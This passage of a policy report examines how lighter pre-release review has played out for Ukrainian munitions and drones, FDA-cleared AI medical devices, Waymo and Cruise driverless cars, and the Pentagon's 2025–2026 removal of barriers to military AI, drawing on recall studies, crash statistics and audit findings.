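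The counts of faulty rounds differ widely. ZN.UA reported a recall of 100,000. The Kyiv Independent reported that Herman Smetanin, the minister for strategic industries, said 54,000 were under suspicion and about 24,000 would be withdrawn. Militarnyi's *All defective mortar shells have been replaced* gives the ministry's final figure as 39,455. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, counted 120,000. Recalled rounds included sound ones, which explains part of the gap, but the SSU called all 120,000 unusable. The ministry had an interest in a low figure, and the SSU was building a criminal case. The ministry's final figure would be only 1.6 percent of the 2.4 million mortar and artillery rounds that Ukraine made that year, so the fault was severe in a few batches but rare overall.

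Smetanin listed shell bodies of the wrong dimensions, leaky packaging around the powder charges and faulty caps. The SSU blamed cheap materials and a primer that failed to light the powder properly. A member of parliament blamed cold and damp, according to Ukrainian News' *Defective mines on front*. These explanations are compatible, since leaky packaging lets damp reach the powder. The role of the fuzes is still disputed. A defence ministry official told the emergency meeting on 21 November that the plant had used a non-standard type, but Smetanin said the substitutes had caused no problems. The plant fitted M-12 fuzes when it repaired the rounds.

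Officials at that meeting told inspectors to test rounds from every batch and to fire more of them, which implies that inspectors had been skipping some batches and firing too few rounds. Ukraine also had no method for testing imported powder. In April 2025 the SSU detained two plant managers and two former military quality officials, and accused the former officials of ignoring the defects and falsifying reports.

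Even a small test of each batch should have exposed the worst batches. If half the rounds in a batch fail, the chance that ten test shots all succeed is about 0.1 percent, and if a fifth fail, it is 11 percent. The test would have missed powder that became damp only after leaving the factory. Ukraine's inspectors had largely stopped acceptance testing of ammunition even though the state had not abolished it, and the result was much the same as if the state had granted a waiver.

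The plant changed the design, dried the powder, sealed it in vacuum packs and replaced the faulty rounds at its own expense. Soldiers complained again in May 2025, reporting range errors of up to 500 metres at identical settings, according to Mezha's *Flight up to 500 meters*. Investigators thought poor storage was the probable cause and recommended new requirements for mortar ammunition, according to *After military complaints, requirements for production and delivery of 120-mm mines*.

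### Soldiers as testers

Supporters of Ukraine's approach argue that soldiers test drones better than any official could. "What flies in Kyiv doesn't fly in Pokrovsk," Taras Chmut, director of a large military charity, said of manufacturers' own trials. Enemy jamming changes too quickly for a test range to reproduce. A unit at the front tests each delivery under real conditions, which the American Navy failed to do with its Mark 14 torpedo.

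This method also finds faults quickly when they are common. If a quarter of drones cannot take off, a unit that opens a box of ten has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one faulty drone. An FPV drone costs about $500 and carries nobody, so a failure usually wastes a mission rather than a life. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a drone regiment, told a conference that manufacturers rework outdated products for free because they would otherwise lose the regiment's business. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon institute, many of the war's technical changes came from soldiers in the field. The Pentagon now plans to gather operators' feedback within days.

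To speed up delivery, Ukraine's procurement agency opened an online market in July 2025 called DOT-Chain Defence, where brigades choose drones and the state pays. In its first two months, orders took an average of ten days to arrive.

Soldiers' reports reached manufacturers less smoothly. From October 2025 soldiers could rate each drone from 1 to 5 and comment on its build quality and resistance to jamming. The Defence Procurement Agency (2025) said that only the military could read the reviews at first and that manufacturers would gain access later. Until then manufacturers relied on direct contact with units, and Veres complained that every second manufacturer blamed the pilot.

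No independent body collects the reports and looks for patterns. An electronic system to support the state's quality checks was still a draft concept in late 2025, according to a letter from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2025). Units can now write off a whole day's lost drones in one document, which saves tired crews paperwork but may make it harder to learn why each drone failed. In RBC-Ukraine's *Виробники заявляють про порушення під час тендерів на дрони* (2026), an industry source complained that a single ministry writes the specifications, buys the drones and controls their quality.

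Manufacturers may also face less risk of losing customers. By October 2026 more than 500 units used the online market, but the ministry was moving purchases to tenders decided mainly on the lowest price, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026). A brigade supplied through a tender cannot drop a bad manufacturer and buy from another.

The mortar rounds are the clearest test of how fast reports move, and the reports about them moved slowly. Soldiers recorded failures from 18 September and a journalist published a video of them on 6 November, but no commander complained formally until 19 November, 62 days after the first recorded failures. ZN.UA attributes such delays to commanders' reluctance to complain openly. Officials met within a day of the complaint reaching the plant. The plant was a state enterprise with a large contract, so it risked less by dissatisfying users than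 a small drone company does.

### Faults that soldiers cannot report

Rare faults are harder to find this way. Suppose, hypothetically, that a flaw in a widely used detonator set off one warhead in 20,000 while soldiers were handling it. A brigade using 1,000 drones a month would have about a 5 percent chance of such an explosion in any month. Across 8 million drones a year, the same flaw would cause 400 explosions, enough to reveal the pattern if somebody pooled the reports. If each report stayed with its unit or manufacturer, every explosion might look like bad luck. NAUDI warned that some drones could endanger their users, but there is no public accident rate for drone crews to check this against.

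Soldiers may also misjudge the cause of the faults they do see. When a radio-controlled drone loses contact several kilometres away, the pilot often cannot tell whether jamming or a bad receiver is to blame, and the wreck is out of reach. Some defects are therefore probably counted as jamming, and vice versa.

The largest gap in the evidence is harm to civilians. A pilot who loses the signal seldom learns where the drone came down, and the people it may have hurt cannot post reviews on a military website. The same applies to a mortar round that lands hundreds of metres from its target. There appears to be no public count of civilians hurt by Ukrainian weapons that malfunctioned. Users' reports can replace some of the testing of whether a weapon works, but they provide little information about harm to people nearby.

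AI guidance makes mistaken strikes harder to detect. Ukraine's first state tender for domestic FPV drones included models with machine vision, according to Babel. The pilot marks a target, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails. If it then hits the wrong thing, the pilot may have no video of the strike. There are no public figures on how often this happens.

Soldiers who tried a more advanced model in 2025, the HX-2 from the German company Helsing, described more basic faults. They said that many of the drones were not ready to fly or crashed soon after take-off, and that few hit their targets, according to DW. Helsing disputed the reports. Neither the soldiers nor the company gave a count of flights, and a low hit rate could come from the guidance software, the airframe or Russian jamming.

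## Civilian AI under light review: medical devices and driverless cars

Nobody publishes a count of the mistakes that AI-guided drones make in Ukraine. Two civilian uses of AI in the United States are better documented, because manufacturers must report medical device recalls and companies must report driverless car crashes. Both also face fewer checks before release than a new drug does. The FDA clears most AI medical devices without a new clinical study, and no federal agency approves a driverless car's software before the car goes on the road.

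### Clearance by similarity

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. For software that marks suspected tumours on a scan, the evidence may be a test on stored images that experts have read. The procedure does not require prospective testing, in which researchers record what happens when doctors use the device on new patients.

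Other routes require more evidence. A new kind of device without a predicate goes through the De Novo procedure, where the manufacturer has to show independently that the device is safe and effective, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Few AI products take either route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that 78 percent of the AI devices the FDA had cleared were for radiology. As the title indicates, researchers had tested about one in 450 of the cleared devices for its effect on patients' health.

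A trial of patient outcomes would be excessive for many of these products. If a program only measures the volume of a heart chamber, comparing its measurements with those of specialists may be enough. The weakness of 510(k) is that each product can serve as the predicate for the next. In an invented example, if the first product finds 95 of 100 tumours and tests are too small to detect that each new product misses two more than its predicate, the fifth successor could find only 85, even though each product appeared equivalent to the one before it.

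### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) is the best-known study of how AI medical devices fare after clearance. It matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database as of November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent. In a recall, the manufacturer may correct the product where it is, for example with new software, instead of taking it back.

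Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as a separate recall, so those 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them, and another 44 involved delayed or lost functions. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share reported for all 510(k) devices.

The researchers then sorted the devices by the evidence in the FDA's public summaries: no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.6 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not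 undergone clinical trials. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

The finding about early recalls is weaker than it looks. The FDA had cleared many of the devices only recently, and a device cleared in late 2023 could not have had a third-year recall by November 2024. Recalls in such a young group will therefore be mostly early, even if its faults appear no sooner than those of other devices. A few products also had many recalls each, and only 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year.

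### Hardware, company size and missing evidence

Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the AI devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors may press these firms to launch products quickly. Large firms also sell more units, so more users have a chance to notice a fault. The study adjusted for whether a company was public but not for how many units of each device were in use, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

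Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They took the list from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of the products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of the stand-alone programs. A manufacturer can recall a scanner that contains AI because a part unrelated to the AI overheats.

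Before adjustment, the newer data are consistent with the 2025 study. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the 218 devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of the 505 with one, a threefold difference that chance would rarely produce. The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and about thirty other characteristics.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
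| Devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Link with missing clinical evidence, after adjustment | Odds of a recall 2.8 times as high | Estimated risk of a recall within a year of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one |
| Uncertainty | 1.6 to 4.7 times | 1.6% to 16.8% without a study; 1.2% to 12.7% with one |
| Strongest link with another characteristic | Publicly traded manufacturer (5.9 times the odds) | Software combined with hardware (4.5 times the rate) |

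In the newer study, the adjusted risk is only about a third higher for devices without a clinical study, and the ranges overlap almost completely. But the model may adjust for too much, because it controls for faults that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing leads to faults and faults lead to recalls, controlling for faults hides part of the harm from poor testing. The true ratio may well lie between the adjusted 1.3 and the unadjusted 3.

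Devices with less clinical evidence therefore have more recalls, and missing tests probably cause some of them. Neither study counted injured patients, so the evidence covers defects rather than accidents. The studies also cannot compare 510(k) with a stricter procedure, because nearly all the devices went through 510(k). They compare manufacturers that reported extra evidence with those that did not, and manufacturers careful enough to report it may differ in other ways too.

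In the newer study, the most common problem among the 43 recalled devices involved how people used the product, and it affected 12 of them. A test on stored images cannot reveal such a problem because no doctor takes part. A short trial with ordinary hospital staff could, for the same reason that operational tests of weapons find faults that scripted tests miss. Lee and colleagues proposed either prospective evaluation or a clearance that expires if the manufacturer does not supply confirmatory data. The second option would resemble accelerated approval for drugs, with an expiry date added.

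### Approving model updates in advance

An AI developer can improve a model every few months by training it on new data. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in the original application, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's current advice.

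A plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned modification, such as retraining on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. A protocol that states which data the manufacturer will use, how it will test the new version and what score the version must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If a new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. A change outside the plan may still require one, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Under this arrangement, the FDA still approves changes, but earlier. This could also improve safety, because a manufacturer facing a long review might otherwise leave a known weakness unfixed.

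The plan has to set a demanding test, however, since the FDA does not examine each result before release. Suppose a protocol requires a new version to find at least 90 of 100 known tumours. A version with a true detection rate of 85 percent would pass about one time in ten. If the manufacturer tried ten such versions, at least one would pass about 65 percent of the time. With 1,000 tumours and the same 90 percent threshold, such a version would almost never pass. Reusing the same test images also makes it more likely that a poor version will pass, because developers gradually learn which versions do well on them.

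No published work appears to compare recalls of devices with and without such plans. In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance on the data and documents that makers of AI devices should submit.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs most of the driverless taxis on American roads. Unlike its rivals, it publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel, so almost all the good evidence on the accident rate of driverless cars is about Waymo.

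The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.3 per million miles. The 68 percent difference implies a rate of about 4 per million for human drivers.

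The researchers had to clean the data before they could compare driverless and human crash rates. Driverless-car companies were reporting even a scraped underside as a crash, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged from the damage and injuries whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. Only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes met that standard. Another team might have chosen a different threshold. But many drivers fail to report crashes that they should, so the estimated human crash rate is probably too low and the true gap is probably wider.

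Waymo's own figures cover more than four times the distance, 220.6 million miles through March 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 94 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 50 for human drivers. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's underlying average is unlikely to be above about 9, less than a fifth of the human figure.

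Waymo's employees did this analysis, but they used public crash reports and described their methods in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo weights the human benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. The resulting benchmark crash rate for San Francisco is three times the rate for Los Angeles, so Waymo's 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. IIHS found only a 35 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different kinds of crashes in different years, which also explains part of the gap.

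Neither result establishes whether Waymo's cars match human drivers on deaths. RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show that they do, and Waymo has not yet driven that far. The human-driver benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo has recently had its most visible problems. And it includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. But the existing mix of drivers is the relevant comparison for a government deciding whether to admit the cars.

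### States with permits and states without

State rules vary widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public, and a second agency licenses passenger rides. Arizona mainly asks the company to certify that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. Texas began requiring state authorisation only in 2026, and Georgia lets driverless cars operate without a special permit. Waymo runs in all four states, so its data allow a rough comparison.

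| City | State review before public use | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Airbag crashes per million miles, Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Permits | 67.1 | 0.70 / 7.25 | 0.31 / 2.13 |
| Los Angeles | Permits | 51.8 | 0.91 / 2.42 | 0.27 / 1.19 |
| Phoenix | Company's certification | 80.6 | 0.57 / 2.03 | 0.32 / 1.38 |
| Austin | None in this period | 15.8 | 0.70 / 3.35 | 0.25 / 2.53 |
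| Atlanta | None | 5.4 | 0.93 / 6.60 | 0.19 / 2.99 |

With its cities combined by mileage, Waymo had 0.79 injury crashes per million miles in California and 0.61 in the three states with lighter rules. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Airbag crashes, which are harder to overlook or dispute, occurred at almost the same rate, 0.29 and 0.30 per million miles. Waymo's airbag crash rate was 83 percent lower than that of local human drivers in California and 82 percent lower in the other three states.

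Waymo's cars therefore do not appear to crash more where the state checks less. This does not show that permits are a burden with no safety benefit, because Waymo uses much the same technology everywhere, so improvements made to satisfy California's officials also reach its cars in Texas. Strict permits are most likely to benefit firms with weaker safety programmes, and those firms publish no mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival owned mainly by General Motors, but could not calculate a crash rate.

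### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her before stopping. Its software misread the collision as an impact from the side, and the car tried to pull over. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

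Cruise met officials the next day and played a video of the accident. The DMV later said that it had seen the footage only up to the car's first stop and that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had probably stopped officials from seeing all of it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings, but none of the employees who attended mentioned it.

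The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. Texas, where Cruise also operated, had no state permit to suspend. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

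Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA required companies to report a serious crash within a day. Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million in September 2024, and in November it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next month.

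Cruise held all the permits it needed, so California's permit system did not prevent the accident, but it did let officials stop the cars within 11 days of receiving the full video. The federal rule did not make Cruise's first account accurate, but it made the omission an offence rather than just an embarrassment. One accident cannot show whether Cruise's cars crashed more than human drivers, but this one does show that a regulator relying on a company's own summary may miss the most important fact, even when the law requires a prompt report.

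### Faults that returned after a recall

Waymo's recent recalls raise a different problem, because the company reported its faults but did not always fix them. In December 2025 it recalled its cars for a software update after some had driven past stopped school buses with red lights flashing. It reported no collisions in its recall filing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

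Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, its fourth recall in 28 months (WFTV, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*, 2026). Some of the cars had driven past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

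Within six days, on 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It nevertheless suspended freeway trips in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the faults (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

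Two more recalls followed on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

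These faults barely appear in the crash statistics, because a car that drives through a closed lane usually hits nobody. The danger is that a worker will occasionally be standing there. The cars can therefore have a low crash rate and still have a persistent fault. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are, since police, other motorists and regulators watch Waymo's cars closely and a software recall is cheap to carry out. The return of a fault after its supposed repair is more informative, because it suggests that the checks on new software did not include enough of the situations that had caused the recall.

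California's permit was useful for this kind of fault because the DMV could narrow it. It removed freeways from the permit and let Waymo continue on city streets, where the evidence of safety is strongest. A regulator that could only approve or ban the whole service would have had to either tolerate the hazard or give up the lower crash rate.

### Looser rules for crash reports

NHTSA introduced its national reporting requirement in 2021 through a Standing General Order, which names the companies that must report. A looser version took effect in June 2025. The table compares the two versions as described in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

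| What companies must report | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist | Within one day, with an update within ten days | Within five days, with an update the next month if there is new information |
| An inflated airbag | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away after a crash | Within five days | Within five days for driverless cars; dropped for cars with driver assistance |
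| Minor crashes of driverless cars | All, once a month | Only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something |
| A month without crashes | A report saying so | Nothing |
| Miles driven | Not required | Not required |

The agency expects the changes to cut the companies' paperwork from about 31,000 hours a year to 19,000. It argued that its staff often did not follow up a one-day report for several days, and that most companies telephone soon after a notable crash anyway. By that argument, the shorter deadline was mostly a burden. Cruise did contact officials promptly, and the problem was what it left out. A five-day deadline might even produce more complete reports, but the first days matter if a dangerous fleet is still on the road.

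Because companies no longer report many minor crashes, researchers cannot directly compare crash counts from before and after June 2025. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the reduced reporting and the lack of action against companies that under-report.

The most useful missing number is mileage. IIHS asked NHTSA to require it in a standard form. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to support comparisons between companies. It can request mileage during an investigation. It also declined to add independent verification, which it said would delay reports and increase the burden. That objection has some merit for individual crashes, where speed matters, but less for mileage, which a company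 that monitors its fleet could easily report once a month.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. A separate proposal, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would ask the public how to assess driverless systems, with the aim of developing repeatable tests of driving behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described this work in July as a response to the cars' mishaps. Such tests would bring some federal review before or during public use. Unless NHTSA also collects mileage, it can measure the tests' effect on the accident rate only for companies that volunteer their mileage.

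## The Pentagon's removal of barriers to AI, 2025–2026

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth cut most of the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office. In January 2026 he created a board that can waive rules that hinder military AI. Seven weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American officers used AI to help choose targets. On the first day an American strike hit a primary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Press reports about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry point mainly to old intelligence that staff did not recheck. They do not establish that AI or the cuts caused the strike, and too little data is public to show whether such mistakes have become more common.

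### A smaller test office

The reforms of the 1990s cut developmental testers but spared the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). On 27 May 2025 Hegseth told that office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to shrink to 30 civilians. It had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Its contractors had to stop work within seven days. The office later regained some posts, and the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 45 in January 2026. The recovery was uneven, with the cyber unit going from 10 posts before the cut to 9 afterwards and the land warfare unit from 19 to 5.

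The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense described this as 90 programmes leaving a list of 173, but 173 is the number that remained. Some programmes left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to watch them. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, noted that the Army's new rifle was among those removed.

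Before the cut, the office had about 2.5 programmes per civilian. Afterwards it had 45 posts and 173 programmes, or 3.8 per post, even though it had shortened the list. It had also lost its contractors. Staff told the GAO that they were covering more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the GAO identified a risk but confirmed no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

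The oversight gap is widest in the Pentagon's fast-track purchases, known as the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require.

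By 31 July 2026 all of the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, according to a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)). The office's evaluations supplied much of the evidence on how weapons performed after the reforms of the 1990s. If the reports stay offline, outsiders will struggle to compare the performance of weapons tested after 2025 in the same way.

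### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" military and lists seven projects to set the pace. Its main argument is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

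Three of the strategy's orders affect review directly. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must have suppliers' latest models ready for military use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so a supplier cannot add restrictions of its own. The strategy also lists test and evaluation, certification and security approval among the "blockers" to eliminate.

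Thirty days can be long enough for a useful test. A computer can put 3,000 questions to a model well within that time, and if the model answered all of them correctly, then by the rule of three we could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 0.1 percent. But that result would apply only to questions like those in the test. The Navy never tested the Mark 14 torpedo under realistic conditions, and a realistic trial of a model, with tired officers, poor data and a deadline, takes longer to arrange.

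The strategy also does not include a test that a new model must pass within the 30 days. The FDA's change control plans for medical AI are stricter on this point, since each update must pass a test the agency has already approved. The Pentagon could set such a test and still meet its deadline.

| Review function | What changed in 2025–2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | DOT&E has fewer staff and oversees fewer programmes | The services still run the tests, and the law still requires them for major programmes |
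| Testing of AI models | The board can waive test rules that are not in law; new models must be ready within 30 days | Congress wants a standard assessment method by June 2027 |
| Security approval | Offices must quickly accept approvals granted elsewhere in the department; the board can waive other steps | Congress has ordered a security framework for AI suppliers |
| Legal sign-off | Suppliers can no longer forbid lawful uses | Senior officials must still approve most autonomous weapons |
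| Surveillance after release | DOT&E's annual reports are no longer on its website | The Pentagon still counts civilian deaths once a year |

### The June memorandum and the rules set by Congress

President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026, replacing one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. The memorandum told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable and controllable. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,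 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the passages on constitutional rights as "lip service".

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as detecting, analysing and repairing malfunctions and attacks. The published text does not use the phrase again or require agencies to report such incidents. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may contain a reporting requirement.

Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive these steps for an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, as Basumallik, Jumper and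 Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*.

The same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to apply it to its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, so a targeting tool used by 300 officers would not qualify. Developers release new models several times a year, so under the 30-day rule several generations could enter service before the first required assessment.

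### The office for responsible AI

The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, meant to make its AI safe and trustworthy, was weak before the new strategy. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises a GAO audit published on 14 October. The office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. By April the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

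GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. That was about 126 for each of the three people in post, although the services do most of the work of applying the rules. Nine of the ten services and agencies GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies for AI or begun to. The Marine Corps told GAO that the tools for assessing AI did not work on classified networks, and the Air Force said suppliers revealed too little about how their models worked. The sample was too small to represent the whole department.

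The council stopped meeting months before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy did not cause the lapse. The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

### The case for moving faster

Hegseth argues that delay is also dangerous. In November 2025 he said that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning it would accept a greater chance of buying something faulty so that troops would get what they need sooner. When he announced the AI strategy, he said the department would now treat barriers such as testing and security approval as operational risks, according to Lopez.

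Like the case for releasing driverless cars early, the argument depends on whether earlier use prevents more deaths than extra faults cause. Neither the strategy nor the June memorandum estimates either number. The argument is strongest for AI models, which go out of date quickly. If a review takes a year and a better model arrives every four months, each model will be about three generations old by the time it is approved.

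Reformers can also cite real administrative burdens. Congress required about 500 reports a year from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, and officials told Fortune (2026) that drafting them with AI takes much less time. The old test rules also had faults. In December 2025 the GAO found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely lacked practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said that moving the office under the department's technology chief had allowed it to work "much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

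A former senior defence official also thought that cutting the test office, DOT&E, was unlikely to make equipment less safe, Defense One reported in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. The official's reason was that the services run the tests and write the first evaluations. DOT&E reviews their plans and gives a second opinion. This view fits the record for 2006 to 2011, when the Pentagon cancelled none of the systems that DOT&E found unreliable.

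Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross answered that the office had found faults in the mine-resistant MRAP vehicle, which its makers then corrected. In their letter, they credited this with saving more than 2,000 lives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). That figure probably counts all the lives saved by the vehicles, not just those saved by the corrections, and estimates of that total are disputed.

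The former official added that a change in testing standards would be a more serious concern than fewer staff. Hegseth's May 2025 order did not appear to change the standards. Eight months later, he gave the Barrier Removal Board the power to waive any testing standard not set by law.

### The case against

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of many barriers "long overdue" but object that the Pentagon lacks the staff, test sites and policies to judge the AI it now adopts so quickly. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with the AI developer Anthropic over limits on the use of its model Claude, the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released four models a year, the Pentagon would have to assess one about every eleven days.

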